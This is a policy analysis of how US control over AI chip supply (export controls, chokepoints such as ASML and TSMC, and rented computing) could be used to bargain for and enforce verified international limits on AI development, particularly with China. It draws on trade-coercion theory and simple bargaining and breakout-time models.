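# Chip supply as a bargaining tool in negotiating and enforcing an AI agreement

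## Chip supply, export controls and what an AI agreement would limit

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips that only a few companies, in a few countries, can make. Those countries could use chip supply as a bargaining tool to obtain limits on AI and then enforce them. They would offer chips to a country that accepts limits and threaten a country that breaks them with a cutoff, which would stop its supply of chips, parts, machines or rented computing. In practice, this mostly concerns the United States and China. American companies design most AI chips, and plants in Taiwan and South Korea make them using Dutch machines. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted what China can buy.

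### Why advanced AI takes so many chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does a great many simple calculations at the same time. An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers using examples, and running the model combines them with what the user types. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do these calculations far faster than the processor in an ordinary computer.

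A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision common in training. Suppose a real run gets 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A single H100 would then take about 800 years to complete a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, the size at which European Union law places extra duties on a developer. Ten thousand H100s would take about a month.

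Developers therefore buy chips in bulk. Leading-edge projects require tens to hundreds of thousands of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public data on AI hardware. An H100 cost about $34,000 at release. Producing one answer with a finished model takes far less computation than training it did, but a popular service answers many people at once, so companies need large fleets of chips for that too.

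Chips differ a lot in speed, so a plain count of them can mislead. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is crude because it ignores memory and the links between chips, both of which matter greatly for running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts one year's growth in 8-bit computing capacity at a factor of 2.6, and growth in the capacity to run AI agents at a factor of 4.6.

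### From design to finished chip

A chip starts as a design, which is a set of files describing its physical layout. Nvidia, in California, is the leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design their own chips, as does Huawei in China. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer even at companies with tens of thousands of employees, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

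Most chip designers don't own a plant that can make their chips. Such a plant needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which etch circuit features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines. Most leading designers send their files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all the world's AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC is also investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

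An AI chip also needs memory that can keep up with its processor, so it uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory placed beside the processor. Three firms outside China make HBM at scale: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. HBM is the most expensive component of the chip, and at the end of 2025 it was perhaps the tightest limit on how many chips the industry could produce. The memory makers ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor on a single base. This packaging process is called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (Epoch AI, *AI chip components documentation*). TSMC dominates it too, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield.

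A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can deny others access to it. Lithography, fabrication, memory and packaging all qualify. But most of the companies involved are based outside the United States. ASML operates under Dutch law, TSMC under Taiwanese law, and two of the three memory makers under South Korean law. American influence over them depends partly on persuading those governments and partly on the unusual reach of US export rules.

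### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, lists goods that companies may not ship to certain destinations without a licence. Advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them fall under two entries, 3A090 and 4A090, which use performance thresholds to define what they cover (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). To get a licence, a company applies to BIS, naming the goods, the buyer and the intended use. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, then approves the application, approves it with conditions or refuses it. For some destinations, it announces in advance that it will refuse by default. Officials can therefore loosen or tighten supply case by case without a new law, which is a large part of why the system would be usable in a negotiation.

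US rules also cover many goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item can fall under US jurisdiction if its maker used specified US technology or software, or equipment derived from it. All leading chip plants depend on such tools. In 2020 the US government used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, which has since built its Ascend AI chips through a separate manufacturing chain. Allied governments still matter, because a US rule is harder to enforce on foreign companies if their own government resents it. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

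The United States introduced its main AI chip controls in three rounds. In October 2022 BIS restricted the sale to China of chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023), Chinese access to foreign plants. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links that it could still sell in China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for link speed and added one for processing power per unit of chip area, which brought both products under the controls. In December 2024 it extended the controls to HBM and more kinds of equipment. All three rounds aimed at denial, which means withholding chips to slow a rival, whatever the rival offers in return. Since 2025 the US government has tightened and relaxed its licensing, partly during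 trade talks.

Enforcement has large gaps. The rules assume that someone can confirm who uses a chip after the sale, spot diversion through third countries and keep restricted customers from renting equivalent computing. Ansari points out that the controls don't provide any of these abilities. Epoch AI notes that current US rules, however, generally permit Chinese customers to use data centres outside China, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, a range wide enough to suggest that chips are hard to track after they are sold.

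### Who has the computing power

The latest national figures, published on October 27, 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, show that 72% of the world's AI compute (computing capacity for AI) since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese press report on the release, put the US share of newly acquired compute at 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, well above its share of compute, because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counts three sites in China among the 60 largest.

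These shares show where chips went, but not who uses them or how many still work. Servers that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia do not count towards China's 10%, and an American data centre counts as American even when its customers are foreign. The estimates also rest largely on customs records, which makes smuggled chips hard to count. Some appear in only one country's records. For example, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

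Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. In the same data, Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total near 20 million and a Chinese holding near 1 million. Adding the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would raise China's share to about 8%, and adding the top of the smuggling range would raise it to about 13%. The United States would still lead in either case, but the size of the stock China would rely on in a cutoff is much less certain.

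### What an agreement might limit, and how others could check

Most proposals for an international AI agreement rely on controlling hardware. The simplest limit is a cap on the FLOP used in a training run. Lawmakers have already used FLOP thresholds, but to trigger reporting and safety duties rather than to prohibit training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above a set size. Ansari observes that both depended on figures supplied by the developers. Rivals negotiating over a strategic technology would be unlikely to accept that.

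A second approach restricts the chips. An agreement could cap how many the world produces, or require owners to register them and keep them in monitored data centres. Two of the eight detailed proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include production caps, and most include some kind of registry of where chips are. Chips are easier to count than operations because they are physical objects from known factories, whereas the owner of a training run can disguise it or split it across several sites.

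Better methods let a developer reach a given ability with fewer operations, so a fixed FLOP cap permits more capable models each year. To slow this, an agreement might ban some kinds of research, such as work on making training more efficient or on having AI systems design their successors. Such research leaves much less of a physical trace than a data centre does, so tracking chips would do little to reveal a breach, though withholding chips might punish one. Checking compliance could become intrusive, as two of the same eight proposals would have governments monitor where AI researchers are employed.

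A verified limit is a restriction on AI development that other parties can confirm is being followed. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the checking into three tasks: making sure that monitored data centres obey the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. For known sites, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) describes inspectors who count chips and install cameras, followed by "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done. A verifier re-runs a sample of the declared work, and the operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. New chips are easier to track because so few plants make them, which is also what would make a supply cutoff possible. Chips might eventually report their own location, an idea that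 *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses as an aid to export enforcement. Hidden chips are the weak point in verification, because satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Most of the technical methods also need years of development. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to engineer, and that another 4 years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often replace the missing technology, so early verification depends on whether governments will let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

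The answers to three questions determine whether it is worth trying to use control of chip supply to negotiate and enforce an AI agreement. Can the government that controls the supply trade access to chips for verified limits when the other country wants to make its own chips? Would that country believe that breaking the limits would lead to a cutoff, and would a cutoff hurt it enough to change its behaviour? And how long will the leverage last, given smuggling, chips already in place and a growing Chinese industry?

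## What makes control of chip supply a source of bargaining power

Leverage is what one party can gain in a negotiation because the other would lose more if supply stopped. How much leverage a government has depends on what it asks for. It might have enough to obtain a crisis hotline but far too little for a ban on large training runs. Leverage also depends on how the two sides' losses compare, and a seller's market share is a poor measure of that.

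### Unequal dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out the basic idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain influence over its neighbours. Both partners gain from trade, or they wouldn't take part, but one may gain much more, and the partner with less to lose can threaten to stop trading. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) trace the modern study of economic coercion to Hirschman's conclusion that this asymmetry is a source of power.

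In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability. A country is sensitive if an interruption in supply hurts it before it has had time to change its policies, and vulnerable if the harm continues after it has done what it can to adjust. A Chinese AI company whose chip shipments stop next month is sensitive, because its new data centre will stand half empty. China is vulnerable only if domestic chips, rented computing and more efficient software still can't fill the gap a few years later. Vulnerability matters more for an AI agreement, because the agreement would have to hold for years.

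A country's leverage over its trading partners depends on more than the size of its economy. The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions on trade data and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than its size would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger estimate in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that American power rests on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. Any American leverage over China in AI would therefore have to come from a few specific goods.

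### Chokepoints in a network

The United States stops others from selling chips that are mostly made elsewhere, so theories about pairs of trading partners fit chips badly. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains this kind of power by the shape of global networks. Companies looking for scale and low costs route their business through a few hubs, and newcomers connect to the hubs that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as a bargaining advantage that an actor gets from its position in a network.

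A government with authority over a hub also needs domestic institutions that can compel the hub to act. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT with the internet. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment messages between the world's banks. The United States and its allies could obtain its records and have banks expelled, as long as they agreed with one another. On the internet, the US government could get data from American companies but had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut off another country.

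Chips are legally similar to SWIFT, since the US government can compel companies but still needs its allies' help. But banks send messages through SWIFT every day, so expulsion hurts at once, whereas a chip leaves the hub on delivery and then works for years without it. This weakens the panopticon effect, as the wide range of smuggling estimates suggests, and means that a cutoff mostly affects future supply. Rented computing is an exception, because the data centre's owner can see the customer and switch the service off.

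### What a cutoff would cost the target

*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) builds a formal model around a participation constraint, which means that the target of a demand complies only if complying leaves it at least as well off as refusing. A threat makes refusing worse, while an inducement, a benefit conditional on compliance, makes complying better. The gap between the two outcomes is the most that the supplier can ask for. In the Suez crisis of 1956, the US government threatened to withdraw its support for the pound while the currency was under attack. Britain pulled its troops out of the canal zone because a currency crisis would have been worse.

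For a threat to cut off goods, they derive the target's loss as

$$L = \frac{\beta}{\sigma - 1}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\Omega}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the share of the target's spending that goes to the goods under threat. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily other goods can replace them, and the formula applies when $\sigma$ is above 1. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, describes how output grows as inputs grow, and $L$ is the fall in the logarithm of consumption.

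If $\beta = 0.8$ and 10% of the target's spending is under threat, the target loses about 8% of its consumption when $\sigma = 2$ and about 2% when $\sigma = 5$. The threat is about four times as strong when substitutes are poor ($\sigma = 2$), even though the supplier's share of the target's spending is the same. Additional control also adds more to the threat as the supplier nears full control. At $\sigma = 5$, raising the share under threat from 10% to 20% adds about 2 percentage points to the loss, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds more than 13.

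Clayton and colleagues conclude that buyers of any single input have almost no alternative to a supplier that controls 95% of it, but have real alternatives if the supplier controls 85%. They argue that American financial power would fall most as a Chinese alternative grew from 1% to 10% of the market, and less with further growth. After 2014, Russia began building its own payment system and connecting to Chinese ones, which they think helps explain why the 2022 financial sanctions had a somewhat muted effect.

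Leverage from chips rests almost entirely on what a government thinks AI will be worth to its armed forces or to later growth. If Beijing came to think of AI as an ordinary industry, Washington would have little to bargain with. Current spending is a poor measure of that expected value, so the formula makes a chip cutoff look trivial when applied to a whole economy. If controlled AI chips were 0.5% of China's spending, losing them would reduce consumption by about 0.4% at $\sigma = 2$, and no government would give up a strategic technology to avoid a loss that small.

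The supplier also has to control the ways around a cutoff. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). A threat to stop only direct sales would leave both routes open. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) shows that a supplier gets the most power from a joint threat, in which a target that breaks one commitment loses many relationships at once. For AI, a joint threat would include finished chips, memory, chipmaking machines, design software and rented computing. The machines matter especially, because a supplier that withheld chips but sold the machines would be helping the target make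 its own chips.

US policy moved in this direction in November 2026. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note by the research firm Rhodium Group, explains that a new BIS rule closed the gap that had let Chinese developers rent American computing overseas. The rule also added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign plants. The rule's effect will depend on enforcement.

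A supplier that badly needs the sale has less leverage, however good its product. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, applies the political scientist William Norris's test, which holds that economic pressure works when the sender needs the trade less than the target does, the target can't buy elsewhere, and the sender's demand is small enough for the target to grant. The essay concludes that a decade of American tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions. Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more in China than in the United States, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earths.

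That verdict is too sweeping for AI chips. The essay's evidence on substitution concerns ordinary goods that companies rerouted through countries such as Vietnam and Mexico, whereas no third country sells an equivalent of ASML's most advanced machines. Norris's point about the size of the demand is harder to answer. If Chinese leaders regard self-sufficiency in advanced technology as a matter of survival, no plausible loss of chips would persuade them to give it up, though they might still accept narrower limits on AI.

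### When a deal exists

These considerations fit into a simple bargaining model. Let $V$ be the value of chip access to the target and $C$ the cost to it of the limits it must accept. Its outside option, $O$, is what it gets if the parties reach no agreement. The target accepts if

$$V - C \ge O$$

The supplier compares $S$, the security it gains from the limits, with $R$, the risk that the chips create. It makes the offer if

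$$S > R$$

Each side counts in its own units, so only comparisons within a line mean anything.

Suppose access is worth 100 to the target, the limits reduce that value by 60, and its outside option is worth 30. Accepting gives the target 40, which is 10 more than refusing. If the supplier gains 80 in security and takes on 50 in risk, it is 30 better off, so both sides gain from a deal. But if the target's outside option rises to 50, perhaps because domestic chips have improved, it will refuse, because accepting still gives it only 40. The deal is lost even though the supplier's chips, limits and interests haven't changed.

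A deal with weaker limits might still be possible. Suppose the supplier's security gain is proportional to the cost of the limits, so that limits costing the target 30 bring a gain of 40. The supplier needs a gain of more than 50, so the limits must cost the target more than 37.5. The target will accept a cost of up to $V - O$. If the target's outside option is worth 30, limits costing between 37.5 and 70 would suit both sides. If it is worth 50, the upper end falls to 50, and at 62.5 no limits would suit both sides. A supplier losing its leverage would therefore have to accept weaker and weaker limits before it lost the chance of a deal altogether.

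Poor verification narrows the range of possible deals by making the supplier less willing to sell. If the supplier thinks the limits will hold with probability $p$, and that broken limits are worth nothing, it would sell the chips only if $80p > 50$, meaning it was more than 62.5% confident that the limits would hold.

More powerful AI would make an agreement easier only if it raised the value of access to chips faster than the combined value of the target's outside option and its loss from the limits. If AI becomes twice as valuable, the target gains twice as much from access, but it may also lose twice as much by giving up part of AI development and by walking away from its own chip programme. Under the first inequality, doubling $V$, $C$ and $O$ together leaves the target's decision unchanged.

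In the model, the target's outside option stays at 30 only if the supplier's threat to withhold chips is believable. Suppose the supplier needs the sale, because selling without conditions would bring its country profits worth 60, against the same risk of 50. It would then rather sell than withhold. If the target knows this, it can expect access without accepting limits, and its outside option rises towards 100.

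*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (*International Organization*, 1988) presents the main theoretical objection to Hirschman and to Keohane and Nye. It argues that a less dependent country can use its strong position to get better commercial terms, but may then have nothing left to trade for political influence. Unequal dependence therefore gives a country political influence only if exchanging economic benefits for political concessions leaves both governments better off than bargaining over commercial terms alone.

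In the first example the target had 10 to spare, so a surcharge that cost it 15 would have ended the deal. The US government's terms for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China include such a charge, 25% of the sale price, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026). A buyer that pays more for its chips will accept fewer limits, so if Washington wants an AI agreement, it would do better to give up the fee.

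### Denial against bargaining

Control of chip supply gives a government bargaining power only if it withholds chips now and would sell them on known terms. An export ban meant purely to deny chips looks the same from outside but gives no such power. A government pursuing denial believes that the risk from the chips exceeds the security it could gain from any limits on offer. It never intends to sell, so the target gains nothing by making concessions. A government that sells freely also has little to bargain with, because the target already has most of what an agreement would give it.

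Rhodium Group's July 2025 note *Back to the Future* makes a similar distinction between foundational and transactional controls. Foundational controls, mainly those on chipmaking equipment, aim to hold back China's AI and chip industries. Transactional controls exist to be traded away. During trade negotiations in 2025, for example, the Trump administration imposed and then withdrew restrictions on chip-design software.

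It can be hard to tell whether a control is foundational or a bargaining chip. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier US limits. When it reversed the ban in July, officials said for the first time that the ban had been a bargaining chip all along. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that lifting it was a concession in return for rare earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such exchange. The distinction matters because if Chinese leaders think a control is foundational, they have no reason to offer concessions for its removal.

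Chinese state media already describe the controls as denial. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) accused US officials of stretching the meaning of national security, and the article said that US pressure could speed China's move to domestic chips. Beijing's official response to the November rule has been more restrained. The Straits Times reported that the Commerce Ministry called the restrictions a breach of understandings between the two presidents but extended a pause on its own mineral export curbs.

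The case for denying chips to a rival is strongest if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual work, is close. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman wrote in January 2026 that chip policy largely depends on this question. They favoured tighter controls at every layer of the supply chain, because a rival racing at full speed would struggle to copy such a technology quickly. Brookings, which reported their argument in February, disagreed, arguing that progress had plateaued and that strict controls would therefore shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market for little benefit. That premise is now outdated. By December, Rhodium Group judged that AI systems able to build their successors without human help might be near, though not yet possible.

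Rhodium Group describes two camps in the current dispute over AI self-improvement. The AI company Anthropic and many security hawks want the United States to use its compute lead while it lasts. They add that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify limits on its pace at home, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others see self-improvement as a normal step in AI development. They expect tighter controls to speed up Chinese self-reliance and lose a chance to keep China dependent on American computing. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports a similar split inside the Trump administration.

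Verified limits would slow China, as the hawks want denial to do, and Beijing might help enforce limits it had agreed to. Dependence gives Washington leverage only if it is prepared to stop selling, a condition that Huang's camp overlooks when it treats dependence as useful in itself. The timing of superintelligence doesn't settle the choice between denial and bargaining. If it is near, each chip sold creates more risk, which favours denial, but each limit on the other side's development also brings more security, which favours a deal. Much depends on whether inspectors could detect cheating in time. If they couldn't, denial would be safer for the United States.

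Rhodium Group's scenarios give a rough idea of what the United States could offer in a negotiation. Under a transactional policy, Chinese firms would rent American computing power through large US cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the government would close off unregulated rental and smuggling and withdraw licences for the H200. The table converts Rhodium Group's estimates into the compute available to Chinese firms as a fraction of the US total.

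| Year and Chinese chip production | Transactional policy | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1/7 | 1/12 |
| 2030, weak growth | 1/5 | 1/17 |
| 2030, strong growth | 1/3 | 1/5 |

If the US total is about the same under both policies and Chinese domestic production grows slowly, strict enforcement would leave Chinese firms in 2030 with less than a third of the compute they could otherwise have. If production grows fast instead, they would still have about three fifths. Access would therefore be a valuable offer if production grows slowly, but a much weaker one if it grows fast. Fast growth would also make denial less effective, so it is a problem for supporters of denial as well as for those who want to negotiate.

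Denying China chips may also encourage it to develop its own, which would weaken the supplier's bargaining power. Clayton and colleagues analysed company earnings calls and analysts' reports and found that Chinese firms had responded to US semiconductor controls by increasing domestic research and development. Their theory suggests that a dominant supplier can keep its power for longer by committing to limited demands, because its customers then have less reason to build alternatives. But relaxing the controls as Chinese chips improve, which Rhodium Group calls a "sliding scale", would give Beijing even more reason to support its chipmakers, because each advance would also bring it better American chips. Tying access to verified limits on AI would avoid this problem, since China would then get better chips by accepting those limits.

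## Offering chips in exchange for verified limits on AI

An exchange of chips for verified limits on AI depends on four conditions:

- The recipient wants the chips enough to accept the limits.
- The other parties can verify the limits.
- The chips don't give the recipient the means to defeat the limits.
- Each side expects the other to keep its word.

As of December 2026, the United States and China are far from meeting these conditions. Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before President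 Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, which gave Beijing little reason to think its access to US chips would last.

### Proposals to trade access for limits

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that comply with safeguards on frontier AI (the largest and most capable models). An International AI Agency would write the safeguards and help judge which countries complied. The agreement is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may export nuclear material and processing equipment only under similar safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

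To qualify, a country would have to regulate its own developers and track its own chips. Belfield expects the rules to grow stricter in stages. Developers would start by notifying their government of training runs above a threshold, which stood at $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024. Later they would also assess risks in advance, protect their models against theft, report what their data centres were doing and submit models to independent tests before release. The agreement would forbid excessively risky training runs but would set no fixed limit on the size of runs.

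A country that stayed out, or that failed the checks, could not build up a large stock of advanced AI chips. It could still buy ordinary chips, and the restriction would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. It could regain full access by complying. Belfield thinks exclusion would hurt because new generations make old chips uncompetitive within years or even months, so a country can't stockpile them. This describes competition between companies well, but a government that wanted to train one forbidden model could use older chips and wait longer.

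Withholding chips is the last step in Belfield's plan. Members would first set up a registry of advanced chips, which could begin with reports from only six companies. They would then audit the chain of owners and require security features on the chips. The plan needs active help only from the few countries that produce the chips.

Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, and that excluded countries might resent it as some resent the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Another objection is that the agreement would antagonise China. Belfield answers that existing controls already deny China all advanced chips, while the agreement would give it a way to obtain them. This answer was stronger in 2024, before China could buy H200s without accepting any limits on AI. Certification would now have to offer China better chips, such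 as Nvidia's newer Blackwells.

Cullen O'Keefe's essay *Chips for Peace* (2024) is named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme to share civilian nuclear technology. It proposes that member states regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting members, partly through controls on chips and cloud computing. O'Keefe offers a wider inducement than Belfield does, because members could share the benefits of AI without handing over the hardware.

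Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed MAGIC, a multinational institution that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI and would share the benefits among its signatories. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources for AI development, such as chips, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money those systems earn. Access and money are safer to share because they add much less to the recipient's capacity to train models, and they might persuade a country with no AI industry to sign. But China has capable models of its own, so access to American ones would probably be worth much less to it than chips.

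### How the chips can undermine the limits

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, showed the risk in Atoms for Peace. The test used plutonium from a research reactor in India. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States the heavy water, both for peaceful purposes. Chips pose the same risk, because a chip that serves hospital patients can later help train a forbidden model.

Arms control specialists call the time a country would need to build a weapon after deciding to break its commitments its breakout time. For a forbidden training run, it is

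$$T = \frac{F}{N r}$$

where $F$ is the number of operations in the run, $N$ the number of H100-equivalents available and $r$ the operations that each completes per second, about $4 \times 10^{14}$ at 40% of peak speed.

Suppose an agreement bans runs above $10^{28}$ FLOP. Chinese companies own roughly 1 million H100-equivalents. If they used all of them for one run, they would reach the threshold in about 290 days. With another 2 million, they would reach it in 96 days. If the other parties needed 120 days to detect the run and respond, China's total would have to stay below about 2.4 million, so suppliers could sell China up to about 1.4 million more.

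That margin could disappear quickly. If better methods halved the computation needed for an equally capable model, the safe total would fall to 1.2 million. The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would by itself take China past it. A supplier that had fixed its deliveries when it signed the agreement would then have sold too much.

Limits also reduce the value of the chips offered in return for them. Let $K$ be what a country's existing chips are worth to it and $V$ what the chips on offer would be worth without limits. If the limits remove a share $t$ of the value of both, accepting leaves the country with $(1-t)(K+V)$ and refusing leaves it with $K$. It will accept only if

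$$t \le \frac{V}{K+V}$$

If the recipient's existing chips are worth 50 and the offer is worth 100, the recipient will accept limits that remove up to two thirds of the value of all its chips. If its existing chips are worth 100, it will give up no more than half, and if they are worth 300, no more than a quarter. When existing chips are worth 100, doubling the offer from 100 to 200 only raises the acceptable loss from half to two thirds, and the extra chips would shorten the breakout time.

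The bargain is easier if the agreement limits one activity and the chips are useful for another. If training runs were capped at $10^{26}$ FLOP, a country with 1 million H100-equivalents could complete the largest permitted run in about three days. More chips would add little to the training it could legally do, but they would let it run finished models (inference) for many more people. Negotiators would therefore want to forbid large training runs and offer chips for inference.

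### Designs for conditional delivery

A supplier could deliver the chips in instalments, each dependent on a clean inspection, so that neither side has to trust the other with the whole bargain at once. But the recipient has less to lose by cheating as fewer instalments remain. Suppose there are ten instalments worth 10 each to the recipient, and breaking the limits is worth 30. After eight deliveries, the recipient would lose only 20 by cheating, so it does better to cheat. An agreement with no final instalment avoids this, and regular new chip generations would make continuing deliveries worth having. A recipient that cheated could still use the chips already delivered, unless they carried licences that expired.

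Suppliers could also insist that the chips stay in registered data centres under inspection. This would make diversion much easier to detect, but a host government could expel the inspectors and keep the hardware. Inspecting imported chips also would not reveal what the country did with its own chips. Beijing would find it harder to seize chips held in a third country, but it would see those sites as less secure.

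Scher and Thiergart consider another design, which restricts what the chips can do by capping the data that flows in and out of a small group of them. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. That connection can carry text to and from users, but not gradients, the numerical adjustments that chips must exchange to train a model together. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology if inspectors had physical access. A group of 128 H100s working alone for a year would complete about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, far too little to train a leading model.

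Weaker restrictions on links have already failed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chips whose links Nvidia had slowed to meet the 2022 export rules. Scher and Thiergart's cap is much stricter, but training methods that need less communication would make it less effective. Inference is also becoming harder to separate from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, and much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which is inference. Inference chips could also run AI agents that do research on better training methods, so a limit on AI-driven research would have to cover the chips that this design treats as safe.

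Renting out computing power gives the supplier the most control, since it can switch the service off. But the customer can copy a finished model and run it elsewhere. The customer also risks being spied on, because it has to put its data and models on a rival's machines. Trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that run only code approved by both parties, would reduce that risk, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand a determined state. A deal based on rented computing would also require the US administration to license what it restricted in November.

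Suppliers could combine these designs, for instance by renting Chinese firms inference chips in a third country under contracts that come up for renewal each year. That would be fairly safe for the United States, but much less attractive to China than chips its companies could own and use as they liked, so Beijing might accept only weak limits in return.

### What research on rewards suggests

David Baldwin's *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971) is the starting point for research on rewards in foreign policy. It points out that a promise costs the sender most when it succeeds, because the reward is then due, while a threat costs most when it fails and has to be carried out. If delivering the reward and carrying out the threat would each cost 20, and each approach has an 80% chance of working, the promise costs 16 on average and the threat costs 4. A government that expects to succeed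 therefore has reason to prefer threats, but promises may bring goodwill that helps on other issues.

Chips are an unusual reward because the country offering them earns money by delivering them. The whole country bears the added security risk, while the profits go to companies that would like to sell with or without an AI agreement.

Baldwin argues that whether something counts as a reward also depends on what the target already expected. When Washington blocked nearly all advanced chip sales to China, permission to buy the H200 would have been a concession. Now that Chinese companies can buy it under licence, making the same sales conditional on AI limits would look like a punishment. Bessent described the H200 as the ceiling, so more powerful chips, or the rented computing that Washington has just restricted, would be a more convincing inducement.

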